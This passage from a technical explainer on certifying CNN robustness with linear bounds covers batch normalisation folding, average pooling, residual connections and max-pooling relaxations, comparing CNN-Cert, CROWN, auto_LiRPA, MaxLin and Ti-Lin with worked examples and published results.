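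With the swap, interval propagation is also exact here. Each output depends on a single input, so ignoring dependence between neurons does not loosen the bounds.

### Folding the layer into a convolution

If the normalisation directly follows a convolution, the two make one convolution with new weights and a new bias:

W′(z; i, k) = s(z)·W(z; i, k)

b′(z) = s(z)·b(z) + d(z)

The folded network computes the same function and has one fewer layer to substitute through. Padding does not change this, because the zeros are added to the filter's input and the normalisation acts on its output.

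Some networks normalise after the activation instead, and the result goes straight into the next convolution. The filter then reads s(k)·y + d(k) from each channel k, which suggests folding forward:

W′(z; i, k) = W(z; i, k)·s(k)

b′(z) = b(z) + Σ W(z; i, k)·d(k)

This is correct away from the border, but it fails at the border with zero padding, because the network adds the zeros after the normalisation and so never shifts them. For example, with the filter (1, 1, 1), no bias, padding 1, s = 1 and d = 2, the filter reads three shifted values in the interior, and the constant is 6. At the left edge it reads one padded zero and two shifted values, so the constant should be 4, but the folded bias is still 6 and every output at the edge is 2 too high. A lower bound computed from the folded network may then exceed the true output, and the verifier could certify a prediction that an attacker can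 change.

One fix is to let the bias depend on position and omit d(k) wherever the filter covers padding. If s(k) isn't zero, another is to pad the un-normalised layer with −d(k)/s(k), which the normalisation maps to zero. CNN-Cert can avoid the problem by not folding. It already has to set the coefficients on padded positions to zero before each substitution, so the shift adds nothing there.

The same border case can arise at the input image, because many classifiers subtract a mean from each colour channel and divide by a standard deviation before applying a padded convolution. A verifier that treats this normalisation as a layer can keep ε in the original pixel units, but one that starts from the normalised image has to divide ε by each channel's standard deviation.

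### Average pooling as a convolution with equal weights

Average pooling replaces each small window of a channel with its mean. For a 2 × 2 window, this is a convolution, usually with a stride of 2, whose weights are ¼ at the four positions in its own channel and 0 in every other channel. The upper and lower bounds again coincide, with coefficients of ¼ and no offset.

Average pooling also folds forward into the next convolution. A 2 × 2 average with stride 2 followed by a 3 × 3 filter with stride 1 equals a single 6 × 6 filter with stride 2, by the size formula for composed kernels. Zero padding between the two layers doesn't prevent this, because the average of zeros is zero and pooling adds no shift. When the pooling layer has padding, some implementations divide by the number of non-padding values in the window, which makes the weights larger at the border. The map is still linear, but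 its weights then depend on position.

Boopathy and colleagues instead describe the output range of average pooling as the average of l and the average of u over the window, and the pooling coefficients they list are for max-pooling. Averaging the limits is sound and gives the tightest range possible from the limits alone, but it discards what the neurons in the window have in common.

In the earlier example with three inputs in [−1, 1], the first layer produces y₁ = x₁ − x₂ and y₂ = x₂ − x₃, each with the range [−2, 2]. Averaging these limits gives [−2, 2] for the mean of y₁ and y₂. Treating the mean as a linear map instead gives ½x₁ − ½x₃, which yields the true range, [−1, 1]. For a row of n such differences, all the middle inputs cancel and the true range of the mean is [−2/n, 2/n], but the averaged limits remain [−2, 2]. The overstatement therefore grows with the size of the window, which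 can be large because some networks average over every position of a channel before the last layer.

A wider range can also cause the verifier to relax the next activation unnecessarily. Suppose the following layer adds 1 to the mean of y₁ and y₂ and applies a ReLU. The true range of its pre-activation is [0, 2], so the neuron is always active and needs no relaxation. The averaged limits give [−1, 3], so the verifier treats the neuron as unstable. A verifier could use the averaged limits only as intermediate bounds and still pass the coefficients through the layer during substitution. The final bound would then keep the dependence on the shared inputs, but the verifier would choose worse relaxation lines than necessary.

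### Why did the certified radius fall with batch normalisation?

Boopathy and colleagues certified two four-layer networks with five filters per layer on MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits. One had batch normalisation and the other did not. The certified radii below use adaptive slopes:

| Norm | Certified radius, with | Certified radius, without | Attack distance, with | Attack distance, without |
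|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞ | 0.0105 | 0.0492 | 0.0785 | 0.1488 |
| ℓ2 | 0.0333 | 0.1794 | 0.8678 | 3.1407 |
| ℓ1 | 0.0604 | 0.3363 | 6.1088 | 14.4516 |

The ℓ∞ radius is 4.7 times smaller with batch normalisation. Because the normalisation layers are affine, they add no slack that could explain this difference, and the normalised network is equivalent to an ordinary convolutional network with different weights and biases. The experiment therefore compares two sets of weights.

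Part of the drop may be because the normalised network is easier to fool. The ℓ∞ attack distance also fell, by a factor of 1.9, although that doesn't show how far the minimum distortion fell. The remaining factor of about 2.5 suggests that the bounds are also looser on the normalised network.

In the same results, Boopathy and colleagues also report a crude certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant, a limit on how fast the whole network's output can change, which they compute by multiplying the sizes of the layers' weights. This gives an ℓ2 radius of 0.0491 on the plain network, well below CNN-Cert's 0.1794, but 0.3023 on the normalised network, about nine times CNN-Cert's 0.0333. If the product includes the normalisation scales, as it must to be sound, then the linear bounds fail to certify most of the ℓ2 robustness that can be proved for the normalised network.

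The shift is the most likely source of extra slack. Suppose a neuron's pre-activation lies in [2, 4] over the ball, so it is always active. If the channel's mean is 3, subtracting it moves the range to [−1, 1]. The neuron is now unstable, with a gap of ½ between Fast-Lin's two lines. The learned β can move the range back, but ordinary training doesn't optimise for that. The scales have a less direct effect. Multiplying a whole layer by the same positive factor s wouldn't loosen the bounds in relative terms, because ReLU(sy) = s·ReLU(y) and the lines scale by s too. Scaling channels by different factors can loosen them, because it changes the relative weight of each channel's errors.

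This explanation remains a guess, because the published results contain no counts of unstable neurons. Boopathy and colleagues trained their networks for 10 epochs (passes through the training data) and tuned the training settings for validation accuracy, so the two training runs may differ in more than the normalisation. The averages cover only 10 random images and target classes. For the plain network, they repeated the measurement on 100 images and got 0.0500 instead of 0.0492, so the small sample probably doesn't explain a factor of 4.7. Having only one trained network of each kind is a bigger weakness, because a second pair might show a different ratio.

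### When the statistics depend on the input

During training, batch normalisation uses the mean and variance of the current batch of images, and it uses running averages only after training, as *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training* (2024) describes. Changing one image during training therefore changes the mean and variance used to normalise that image and every other image in the batch.

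During training, the layer is not affine, because it normalises each value using the mean and standard deviation of the current batch. If a batch contributes just two values, a and b, to a channel, their mean is (a + b)/2 and their standard deviation is |a − b|/2. Without ε_bn, γ and β, the normalised value of a is then 1 if a > b and −1 if a < b, however far apart they are. This is a step function of a, whereas the trained layer's output is a straight line.

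A sound bound on such a layer has to enclose the statistics too. *Function-Space Certification for Neural Operators* (2026) does this for networks that map whole functions to functions and normalise by the current hidden values. If every value in the group is known to within r, the value minus the mean is known to within 2r, and the denominator, here called a, to within r. With fixed statistics the error in the output would be |γ|r/a. Combining the two limits, for a value at distance a from the mean and r < a, gives at most

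3|γ|r/(a − r)

so the guaranteed error is more than three times as large.

Certified training, which trains a network on a loss computed from its bounds, usually avoids this complication. *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2021) computes the statistics from the unperturbed images and holds them constant while propagating the intervals. The resulting bound ignores how a perturbation would change the statistics. This doesn't affect the validity of later certificates, because a verifier computes them after training, when the statistics are constant.

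Shi and colleagues had a specific reason for adding the layer. Training with interval propagation tends to push neurons into the always-inactive state, where their bounds are tightest, and a network with too many dead neurons classifies badly. Normalisation moves the centres of the ranges back towards zero. They tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, with ε = 8/255 under ℓ∞ and a seven-layer network, training each version five times. The verified error is the share of test images for which interval propagation could not prove the correct class:

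| Batch normalisation | Verified error, 70 epochs | Verified error, 160 epochs | Ordinary error, 160 epochs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.18% | 69.43% | 57.08% |
| After convolutions only | 71.12% | 69.21% | 57.21% |
| Also after the hidden fully connected layer | 69.88% | 67.01% | 53.80% |

Most of the benefit appeared only when every hidden layer had normalisation and training was long enough. After 70 epochs, normalising the convolutions alone increased the verified error. Adding the new weight initialisation and two penalty terms lowered the verified error at 160 epochs further, to 65.58%.

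This doesn't contradict the 2018 comparison. Nothing in ordinary training keeps ranges away from zero, so centring them can create unstable neurons without raising the loss. In certified training, loose bounds raise the loss directly, so the network has to keep its ranges narrow, and the normalisation prevents it from switching neurons off to do so.

Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2024), in *CTBENCH*, call clean-input statistics the best practice so far, but found two faults in how existing code sets them. Some programs split a large batch into parts to save memory and normalised each part by its own statistics, which are noisier. Others used the running averages for the attack and the robust part of the loss, but the batch's statistics for the ordinary part, so a single training step combined losses from two different networks. Mao and colleagues instead compute the statistics once from the full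 clean batch and use them for the whole step.

CTBench reports higher certified accuracy in almost all settings and presents this as evidence that the statistics matter. But it also retuned the training settings and changed the regularisation, so the gains don't isolate the effect of batch normalisation. For CROWN-IBP, a training method that combines interval and CROWN bounds, certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at ε = 2/255 rose from a published 53.97% to 57.11%. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training*, later reached 60.94% with an automated search over training settings. Their networks had the now standard seven-layer design with batch normalisation before every ReLU, and they checked that their code roughly reproduced earlier results when given the earlier settings. Tuning can therefore produce a gain as large as CTBench's without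 changing how batch normalisation works.

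## How are residual connections handled?

The addition in a residual connection is affine, so it does not itself loosen a linear bound. But the block's input feeds both the convolutions and the skip connection around them, and the bound stays tight only if the method combines the two paths at the right point in the computation.

### The bound for one block

CNN-Cert's residual block has two convolutions with an activation between them. Write h for the block's input, v for the output of the first convolution and y for the output of the block:

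v = W₁ * h + b₁

y = W₂ * σ(v) + b₂ + h

For the upper bound, Boopathy and colleagues relax the activation as they would in a plain convolutional layer and leave h alone:

y ≤ A_U,act * v + B_U,act + h

Here A_U,act and B_U,act are the coefficient tensor and offset for an activation followed by a convolution, and B_U,act already contains b₂. Inserting the equation for v gives a bound in terms of h only, with

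A_U,res = A_U,act * W₁ + I

B_U,res = A_U,act * b₁ + B_U,act

The formulas for the lower bound are the same, with L in place of U. The same I appears in both bounds, so the skip connection adds nothing to the gap between them.

I is the kernel that copies its input. For output channel z and input channel k, it has a single 1 at the centre if k = z, and zeros everywhere else. Take a row of values with one channel, W₁ = (1, 1, 1), W₂ = (1, −2, 1) and padding 1 in both layers. If every hidden neuron has a range symmetric about zero, Fast-Lin's slopes are all ½ and A_act is (½, −1, ½). Composing it with W₁ gives (½, −½, 0, −½, ½), and adding I gives

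(½, −½, 1, −½, ½)

The bound still has the form of a convolution. If h is the output of an activation, as in many residual networks, the next step splits these combined coefficients by sign.

### When the shortcut is a convolution

Some blocks halve the resolution and increase the number of channels. Then h and y have different shapes, and the network cannot simply add them. A common solution is to put a 1 × 1 convolution on the shortcut, with the same overall stride as the block. Each of its outputs is a weighted sum of the channels at one position. With weights S and bias c, the coefficient tensor becomes

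A_U,res = A_U,act * W₁ + S

and the offset gains c. S sits where the identity had its 1s, but it can have a nonzero weight for every pair of input and output channels. If batch normalisation follows the 1 × 1 convolution, it folds into S and c.

The composed kernel of the main path is larger than 1 × 1, so S must be placed at the right position within it. Suppose the first convolution has size 3, stride 2 and padding 1, and the second has size 3, stride 1 and padding 1. The index formula for composed kernels gives size 7, stride 2 and padding 3, so output t reads the inputs 2t + m − 3 for m = 0, …, 6. The shortcut reads input 2t, so S belongs at m = 3, the centre. This position depends on the padding. Some libraries pad a strided convolution of this kind only at the far end of an even-sized input, in which case the composed padding at the near end is 2 and S belongs at m = 2. Placing S at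 the centre would then attach its weights to the wrong pixels and could make the bound unsound.

Boopathy and colleagues derive bounds only for the identity shortcut. Their formulas for general strides and padding still add the identity term I, which works only when a block's output has the same shape as its input.

### Adding the paths before taking the extremes

The smallest useful example has one input x in [−1, 1] and the block

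y = x − ReLU(x)

For positive x the two terms cancel, and for negative x the ReLU is zero, so the true range is [−1, 0]. Interval propagation adds the skip's range, [−1, 1], to the branch's range, [−1, 0], and gets [−2, 1].

For the linear bound, the ReLU lies between αx and (x + 1)/2. It enters with a minus sign, so the upper bound on y uses the lower line and the lower bound uses the upper line:

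½x − ½ ≤ y ≤ (1 − α)x

The skip's coefficient of 1 has already combined with the branch's coefficients here. A method could instead concretise the branch by itself and then add the range of x, but this throws away the fact that both paths carry the same x:

| Lower slope α | Add the linear functions, then concretise | Concretise each path, then add |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | [−1, 1] | [−2, 1] |
| 0.5 | [−1, 0.5] | [−2, 1.5] |
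| 1 | [−1, 0] | [−2, 2] |

With α = 1, the value CROWN uses for this range, adding the functions before concretising gives the exact range. Concretising first gives a range four times as wide, which is also wider than the range from interval propagation.

CROWN's slope gives a loose bound if the branch has the opposite sign. For y = x + ReLU(x), the true range is [−1, 2]. Interval propagation gives this range exactly, because neither path decreases as x grows, so both reach their extremes at the same input. The linear lower bound is (1 + α)x, whose minimum is −(1 + α). This is exact for α = 0, but CROWN's α = 1 gives −2. Fast-Lin's slope of ½ overshoots by 0.5 in both examples, while CROWN's overshoots by 1 here and 0 in the other. The better slope depends on the branch's sign relative to the skip connection, which CROWN's rule does not use.

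### Forks in a general network

A residual network is a directed graph in which each node is an operation and each arrow carries its result to another operation. Backward substitution follows the arrows in reverse. An addition node passes its coefficient unchanged to both inputs. At a fork, where one result feeds several later operations, the method has to add the coefficients arriving from those operations. If the forked result comes from an activation, the method should choose between the upper and lower line only after this addition.

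Let h = ReLU(v) with v in [−1, 1], and let a residual block compute y = h − ReLU(h). Since h is never negative, the inner ReLU changes nothing and y is always 0. Going backwards, the skip returns a coefficient of +1 to h and the branch returns −1. The sum is 0, so the bound needs no line for h and gives exactly 0. If the method relaxed each contribution as it arrived, +h would take the upper line and −h the lower one:

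(v + 1)/2 − αv = ½ + (½ − α)v

The maximum over the range is ½ + |½ − α|, which is at least ½ for any α and equals 1 when α is 0 or 1.

Partial cancellation also matters, because the absolute value of a neuron's coefficient multiplies the gap between its two lines. With contributions of 3 and −2, the multiplier is 1 if the method adds them before relaxing the neuron and 5 if it relaxes the neuron separately for each contribution. Relaxing too early is still sound, because each replacement is a valid inequality, but it loosens the bound and repeats work. Overwriting one contribution with another drops a term, so the result may not be a valid bound.

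A chain of n residual blocks has 2ⁿ paths from input to output, since each block offers two. The method does not need to track these paths separately, because it adds the two branches' contributions at the fork where each block starts and passes one set of coefficients back to the block before.

The same reasoning affects how to use A_res inside a deeper network. Computing each block's upper and lower bounds once, then picking between them by the sign of the later coefficients, is sound but fixes the lines inside the block too early. Suppose two channels of a block's output are h₁ + ReLU(v) and h₂ + ReLU(v), and a later layer subtracts the second from the first. The ReLU terms cancel if the later coefficients are propagated back through the block. With precomputed block bounds they don't, and the gap between the ReLU's upper and lower lines stays in the result. Boopathy and colleagues describe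 bounding each block and plugging in the result, which leaves open which of these two methods to use for residual blocks.

### From residual blocks to arbitrary graphs

For several years, each new architecture needed its own derivation and code. *Automatic Perturbation Analysis for Scalable Certified Robustness and Beyond* (Xu, Shi et al., 2020) replaced these with a single procedure for any computational graph without loops, released as the library auto_LiRPA. The library derives the bounds from the graph of an ordinary PyTorch model, much as deep-learning software derives gradients.

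The procedure stores a coefficient matrix A_i for every node i. At the start, the output node o has the identity matrix and all others have zero, so the bound says only that the output is at most itself. From then on, the inequality

h_o ≤ Σ A_i h_i + d

holds after every step, where h_i is the value of node i and d is the offset so far. A matching inequality holds from below. Each step takes one node, replaces its term with a linear function of the node's own inputs, adds the new coefficients to those already stored there, and clears the node. Affine nodes use their weights for this, and activations use the sign rule. When only the inputs of the network have nonzero coefficients, the bound is complete. Xu and colleagues prove soundness this way, as every replacement preserves the inequality.

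A counter at each node enforces the waiting at forks. It starts at the number of later operations that use the node's result and lead to the output being bounded. It drops by one each time one of these operations sends back its coefficients, and the procedure processes the node when the counter reaches zero. For example, to find the intermediate bounds on v inside a residual block, the procedure treats v as the output. The block's input feeds both the first convolution and the skip, but only the convolution leads to v. If the counter started at 2, it would never reach zero, and the substitution would stop before it reached the image. A preliminary pass through the graph finds the right starting counts.

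Paths that meet by addition are easy to handle because addition is linear. Transformers, the networks behind most language models, also multiply computed values by each other. A product ab isn't linear, so it needs a relaxation with lower and upper bounds of the form αa + βb + γ that hold over the ranges of a and b. The backward pass then carries the coefficients to both factors and sums them where paths forked earlier, as usual.

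Xu and colleagues used the library for certified training on architectures that earlier linear methods had not supported. One was DenseNet, in which a layer reads the outputs of many earlier layers, and another was ResNeXt, a residual network whose blocks contain many parallel branches. They also trained WideResNet, a residual network with many channels per layer. Interval propagation supplied the intermediate bounds, and backward substitution handled the last layer. Their verified errors under ℓ∞, on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and on Tiny ImageNet (photographs in 200 classes) at ε = 1/255, were:

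| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Seven-layer convolutional | 66.62% | 87.31% |
| DenseNet | 67.57% | 85.44% |
| WideResNet | 67.77% | 84.14% |
| ResNeXt | 68.25% | 86.95% |

The plain network had the lowest error on CIFAR-10 and the highest on Tiny ImageNet. The networks differ in much more than their connections, so these results are weak evidence of whether skip connections themselves help certification.

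In *Scaling Polyhedral Neural Network Verification on GPUs*, Müller, Serre and colleagues (2020) built a more specialised verifier, GPUPoly, and ran it on residual networks with up to 34 layers and almost a million neurons. GPUPoly substitutes back through the two branches of a block separately, then adds the two coefficient matrices entry by entry where the branches meet at the start of the block. Their example has a convolution on each branch, so it covers shortcuts with a 1 × 1 convolution. The branches can depend on patches of different sizes, which the program must align correctly. They omit the details for lack of space, but the alignment is the one worked out above for S.

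GPUPoly uses the bounds of an earlier method, DeepPoly, which are as precise as CROWN's. DeepPoly also concretises the bound after each substitution step and keeps the tightest value. This can compensate for a bad slope in a residual block. For y = x + ReLU(x) with α = 1, full substitution gives a lower limit of −2, but the step before it, which uses only the ranges of x and ReLU(x), gives −1, the true minimum. DeepPoly keeps the linear functions as well as this value, so it can still benefit from cancellation in earlier layers.

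### The same sum in a dual network

Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018), in *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, had already covered skip connections earlier in the year that CNN-Cert appeared. They started from optimisation theory. In their formulation, any layer may read all earlier layers:

z_i = Σ f_ij(z_j), summed over j < i

The search for the worst input is then a minimisation problem with one constraint per layer. Its dual is a second problem with a vector ν_i for each layer, and any feasible value of the dual is a lower bound on the original minimum. Without skips, one can derive the dual one constraint at a time, but skips make the same z_i appear in several constraints. Wong and colleagues therefore regroup the terms by layer and use a single inner maximisation for all occurrences of z_i.

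The resulting dual network runs from the output to the input and keeps each skip connection, but reversed. A linear layer with weights W multiplies ν by the transpose of W, and its bias adds a term to the bound. An unstable ReLU multiplies ν by u/(u − l). If a layer feeds two paths in the original network, its ν is the sum of the vectors that come back along both paths. Apart from a change of sign, the ν vectors are the coefficients of Fast-Lin's linear bound.

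The example y = x − ReLU(x) on [−1, 1] confirms this. To minimise y, the dual network starts with ν = −1. The skip returns −1 and the branch returns +1 · ½, so the total at the input is −½. The norm term subtracts ½. The ReLU term subtracts another ½, because the dual bound subtracts −l times the positive part of ν at each unstable neuron. The lower bound is therefore −1. Minimising −y in the same way gives −½, so y is at most 0.5. These are the limits in the table for α = 0.5.

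Fast-Lin's upper and lower lines are parallel, so the slope doesn't depend on the sign of the coefficient. Relaxing before adding at a fork would therefore still give the right coefficients, but the offset would be looser, because the positive part of a sum can be smaller than the sum of the positive parts. With CROWN's lines, both the coefficients and the offset would change.

### CNN-Cert's results on residual networks

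Boopathy and colleagues tested CNN-Cert on residual networks for MNIST with two to five blocks, each with two convolutions. The results below are averages over ten test images for ReLU networks. "Fixed" means Fast-Lin's parallel lines and "adaptive" means CROWN's slopes:

| Blocks | Norm | Radius, fixed | Radius, adaptive | Attack distance | Time per image, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | ℓ∞ | 0.0183 | 0.0197 | 0.0348 | 2.25 s |
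| 2 | ℓ2 | 0.0653 | 0.0739 | 0.2892 | 2.25 s |
| 2 | ℓ1 | 0.1188 | 0.1333 | 4.8225 | 2.22 s |
| 3 | ℓ∞ | 0.0179 | 0.0202 | 0.0423 | 10.04 s |
| 3 | ℓ2 | 0.0767 | 0.0809 | 0.3884 | 10.11 s |
| 3 | ℓ1 | 0.1461 | 0.1514 | 5.9454 | 10.15 s |
| 4 | ℓ∞ | 0.0153 | 0.0166 | 0.0676 | 28.18 s |
| 4 | ℓ2 | 0.0614 | 0.0683 | 1.0094 | 28.20 s |
| 4 | ℓ1 | 0.1012 | 0.1241 | 9.1925 | 28.53 s |
| 5 | ℓ∞ | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | none given | 63.87 s |
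| 5 | ℓ2 | 0.0361 | 0.0283 | none given | 66.22 s |
| 5 | ℓ1 | 0.0756 | 0.0525 | none given | 63.72 s |

Under ℓ∞, the attack distance is 1.8 times the adaptive radius for two blocks and 4.1 times for four. Under ℓ2, the ratio rises from 3.9 to about 15. The four-block network was harder to attack than the two-block one, yet its certificates were smaller, so either the bounds were looser or the attack was weaker on it. The table can't isolate the effect of residual connections, because each depth is a separately trained network and there are no matching networks without skip connections.

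The running time grows roughly as the number of blocks to the power 3.6 over this range. The absolute times depend on the machine. In the code that Boopathy and colleagues published, a sample log for the two-block network has the same ℓ∞ radii but a running time of about 1.5 seconds per image.

With five blocks, adaptive slopes reduced the average ℓ2 radius by 22% and the ℓ1 radius by 31%. The paper's main text covers only two to four blocks, where adaptive slopes always helped, and the five-block results are in the appendix without an explanation. The x + ReLU(x) example shows one way adaptive slopes can reduce the radius. Another possible cause is the bisection search, which can miss a larger radius when CROWN's slopes switch between 0 and 1. Per-image results would help distinguish these causes, but the paper reports only averages. Since both choices of slope give sound certificates, a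 user can run both and keep the larger radius for each image, with about twice the computation.

Boopathy and colleagues also certified residual networks with smooth activations. With three blocks, the ℓ∞ radii were 0.0042 for sigmoid, 0.0058 for tanh and 0.0048 for arctan, compared with 0.0202 for ReLU. With five blocks, the radii for all three smooth activations were between 0.0075 and 0.0110, larger than for ReLU. They report no attack distances for the smooth networks, so it is unclear how much of these differences comes from the bounds and how much from the networks.

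## How can the maximum in a pooling layer be bounded by linear functions?

Unlike average pooling and residual addition, max-pooling is not affine, so it needs a relaxation. An activation has one input, but a pooling window usually has four, so each bound is a linear function of four variables. This function can be pictured as a plane above or below the graph of the maximum. Several methods differ only in which planes they use, and on some networks this choice alone doubles the certified radius.

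Below, x₁, …, x_n are the values in one window (not pixels), and l_i and u_i are the lower and upper limits on x_i.

### Windows that need little or no relaxation

If the lower limit of one input x_i is at least as high as the upper limits of all the others, the output is always x_i, so both planes can be x_i.

More often, the limits rule out only some of the inputs. If u_i ≤ l_j, then x_i can never exceed x_j, so the method discards x_i by giving it a coefficient of 0. In a window with the ranges [0, 2], [−1, 1], [−3, −1] and [−2, 0], the last two inputs can't exceed the first, so only the first two need to be compared. Among the remaining inputs, the highest lower limit is below the lowest upper limit.

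This test doesn't account for dependence between the inputs. For example, if x₁ = s and x₂ = s − 0.5, with s in [−1, 1], then x₁ is always larger. But the ranges [−1, 1] and [−1.5, 0.5] overlap, so the test keeps both inputs.

### CNN-Cert's planes

For the inputs that remain, Boopathy and colleagues use the upper plane

U(x) = Σ c_i(x_i − l_i) + γ, with c_i = (u_i − γ)/(u_i − l_i)

where γ is one number for the whole window. If every input is at its lower limit, the plane has the value γ. If one input then rises to u_i, the plane rises to u_i as well, which is the true maximum at that point. The plane therefore touches the graph of the maximum at n corners of the box of possible inputs.

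To find γ, they first compute

γ₀ = (Σ u_i/(u_i − l_i) − 1) / Σ 1/(u_i − l_i)

which is the value at which the coefficients c_i add up to 1. They then clip it to the interval from the highest lower limit to the lowest upper limit:

γ = min{max{γ₀, max l_i}, min u_i}

The clipping keeps every c_i between 0 and 1, because c_i ≤ 1 requires γ ≥ l_i and c_i ≥ 0 requires γ ≤ u_i. Only the upper clip can have an effect. At γ = max l_i, one coefficient equals 1 and the others are nonnegative, so their sum is at least 1. The sum falls as γ rises, so γ₀ can't be below max l_i.

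The proof that U is never below the maximum has three cases and uses the fractions t_i = (x_i − l_i)/(u_i − l_i), which measure how far along its range each input lies.

- **The fractions add up to 1.** The point x is then a weighted average of the n corners where the plane touches the graph, with weights t_i. Since U is linear, U(x) = Σ t_i u_i. The maximum is convex, so its value at x is at most the same weighted average of its corner values, which is also Σ t_i u_i.
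- **They add up to more than 1.** Lower the inputs other than the largest towards their lower limits until the sum is 1. This always works, because if they all reached their lower limits, only the fraction of the largest input would remain, and it is at most 1. The maximum stays the same and U does not rise, since no coefficient is negative. U is at least the maximum at the new point by the previous case, so it was at the old point too.
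- **They add up to less than 1.** Raise the largest input by some δ until the sum is 1. The maximum rises by δ, and U rises by at most δ because no coefficient exceeds 1. If U is at least the maximum afterwards, it was before.

(In the second case, the printed proof lowers all the other inputs by the same amount, which could push one below its limit. Moving each towards its own limit avoids this.)

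The lower plane has the same coefficients:

L(x) = Σ c_i(x_i − η) + η

If the coefficients add up to 1, η cancels and L is a weighted average of the inputs, which can't exceed the largest of them. If clipping has made their sum G greater than 1, η is the highest upper limit in the window, and L is at most η + G(M − η), where M is the maximum. Since M − η is zero or negative, multiplying it by G > 1 can't increase it, so L ≤ M. Boopathy and colleagues also give a rule for G < 1, with η equal to the lowest lower limit, but this case doesn't arise once the method has discarded the inputs that can't be the maximum.

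Backward substitution selects one of the two planes by the same sign rule it uses for the lines around an activation. The c_i then become entries of the coefficient tensor, so the bound keeps the form of a convolution.

### Other planes for the same window

The soundness proof holds for any γ between max l_i and min u_i, so γ₀ is one of many valid choices. Later methods make other choices, and some use fewer inputs.

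DeepPoly bounds the maximum below by a single input and above by a constant, the largest upper bound of any input in the window. The constant is sound, but it does not capture how the maximum varies with the inputs.

Xiao, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *Towards General Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Convolutional Neural Networks*, introduced MaxLin, whose upper plane depends on one input. Let u_i and u_j be the highest and second-highest upper limits. Unless x_i is always the largest, the plane is

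(u_i − u_j)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i) + u_j

The upper plane rises from u_j to u_i as x_i increases across its range. It is never below x_i or u_j, and no other input can exceed u_j, so the plane is never below the maximum. The lower plane equals the input whose range has the highest midpoint.

Ti-Lin has the same lower plane but uses two inputs above. It circulated as a preprint from 2022, and Xiao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone*, published the current version. They list four cases. One is the window where x_i is always the largest, and the other three fit a single formula:

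(u_i − γ)/(u_i − l_i) · (x_i − l_i) + (u_j − γ)/(u_j − l_j) · (x_j − l_j) + γ

Here γ is the largest of l_i, l_j and u_k, where u_k is the third-highest upper limit. This is CNN-Cert's formula restricted to two inputs. Raising γ to u_j removes the second term and leaves MaxLin's plane. Ti-Lin and MaxLin therefore use the same formula, Ti-Lin with the lowest sound value of γ and MaxLin with the highest possible value.

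If x₁ is in [0, 2] and x₂ is in [−1, 1], CNN-Cert has γ₀ = (1 + ½ − 1)/(½ + ½) = 0.5, which needs no clipping. Ti-Lin has γ = 0 and MaxLin has γ = 1. The true maximum is 1 at the midpoint of the box, where x₁ = 1 and x₂ = 0, and at most 2 over the whole box.

| Method | Upper plane | At the midpoint | Largest value | Lower plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ti-Lin | x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | x₁ |
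| CNN-Cert | 0.75·x₁ + 0.25·x₂ + 0.75 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.75·x₁ + 0.25·x₂ |
| MaxLin | 0.5·x₁ + 1 | 1.5 | 2 | x₁ |
| DeepPoly | 2 | 2 | 2 | x₁ |

### A small average gap or a small maximum?

Ti-Lin is designed to minimise the volume between the upper and lower planes. The average of a linear function over a box equals its value at the midpoint, so this volume is smallest when the upper plane is as low as possible at the midpoint and the lower plane is as high as possible there.

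A sound lower plane cannot exceed the true maximum at the midpoint, which is the largest of the inputs' midpoints. The input with that midpoint, used as the lower plane, reaches this value, so it is optimal. CNN-Cert's weighted average is generally lower there, at 0.75 instead of 1 in the example.

The maximum is u_i at the corner where x_i is at its upper limit and all other inputs are at their lower limits, and u_j at the opposite corner. The midpoint of the box lies halfway between these corners, so any sound upper plane has a value of at least (u_i + u_j)/2 there. Xiao and colleagues use this argument to prove that Ti-Lin is optimal for a single pooling window, a property they call "neuron-wise tightest".

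But other planes reach the same value. At the midpoint, the two-input formula gives

(u_i − γ)/2 + (u_j − γ)/2 + γ = (u_i + u_j)/2

whatever γ is. MaxLin's upper plane therefore leaves exactly as little volume as Ti-Lin's, and the criterion can't decide between them. They differ in their largest value over the box, which is u_i + u_j − γ. MaxLin's is u_i, the true maximum, while Ti-Lin's can be much higher.

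An upper plane with a low maximum is useful if the pooled value is the quantity of interest, but later layers combine that value with others. Suppose a later layer computes max(x₁, x₂) − x₁ − x₂ in the same example. This equals −min(x₁, x₂), which is at most 1. Substituting the upper planes gives an upper bound of 1 for Ti-Lin, 1.5 for CNN-Cert, 2 for MaxLin and 3 for DeepPoly, which reverses the order of the first three when ranked by maximum. The best plane therefore depends on the later layers, as does the best lower line for a ReLU.

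Because the maximum is convex, a plane that lies on or above it at every corner of the box does so throughout the box. The tightest upper planes are therefore the upper faces of the convex hull of the corner values. In the example, the hull has two upper faces, x₁ + 0.5·x₂ + 0.5 and 0.5·x₁ + 1, which are the planes of Ti-Lin and MaxLin. CNN-Cert's plane is their average.

3DCertify, a verifier for networks that classify three-dimensional point clouds, searches among such planes. According to Xiao and colleagues, it generates candidates with the double description method, a standard algorithm for converting between the corners and faces of a polytope, and then tries to find the best one. The box of possible inputs to a 2 × 2 window has 16 corners, so this takes more computation than finding the highest upper limits.

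### Four inputs instead of two

CNN-Cert's plane does well in the example partly because the window has only two inputs. For n inputs, its value at the midpoint is

½Σu_i − (n/2 − 1)γ

and its largest value is Σu_i − (n − 1)γ. With more than two inputs, both fall as γ rises. The best γ by either measure is then the highest one allowed, min u_i, and CNN-Cert's γ₀ is often lower.

Let four inputs all have the range [−1, 1]. Then γ₀ = 0.5, every coefficient is ¼, and CNN-Cert's upper plane is

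¼(x₁ + x₂ + x₃ + x₄) + 1.5

CNN-Cert's plane has the value 1.5 at the midpoint and a maximum of 2.5. With γ = 1, the same formula gives the constant 1, as do MaxLin, Ti-Lin and DeepPoly. CNN-Cert's plane is below this constant only where the four inputs sum to less than −2. Pooling windows are usually 2 × 2, so this looser bound is probably a large part of why the newer planes certify so much more in the experiments.

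### Rewriting the maximum with ReLUs

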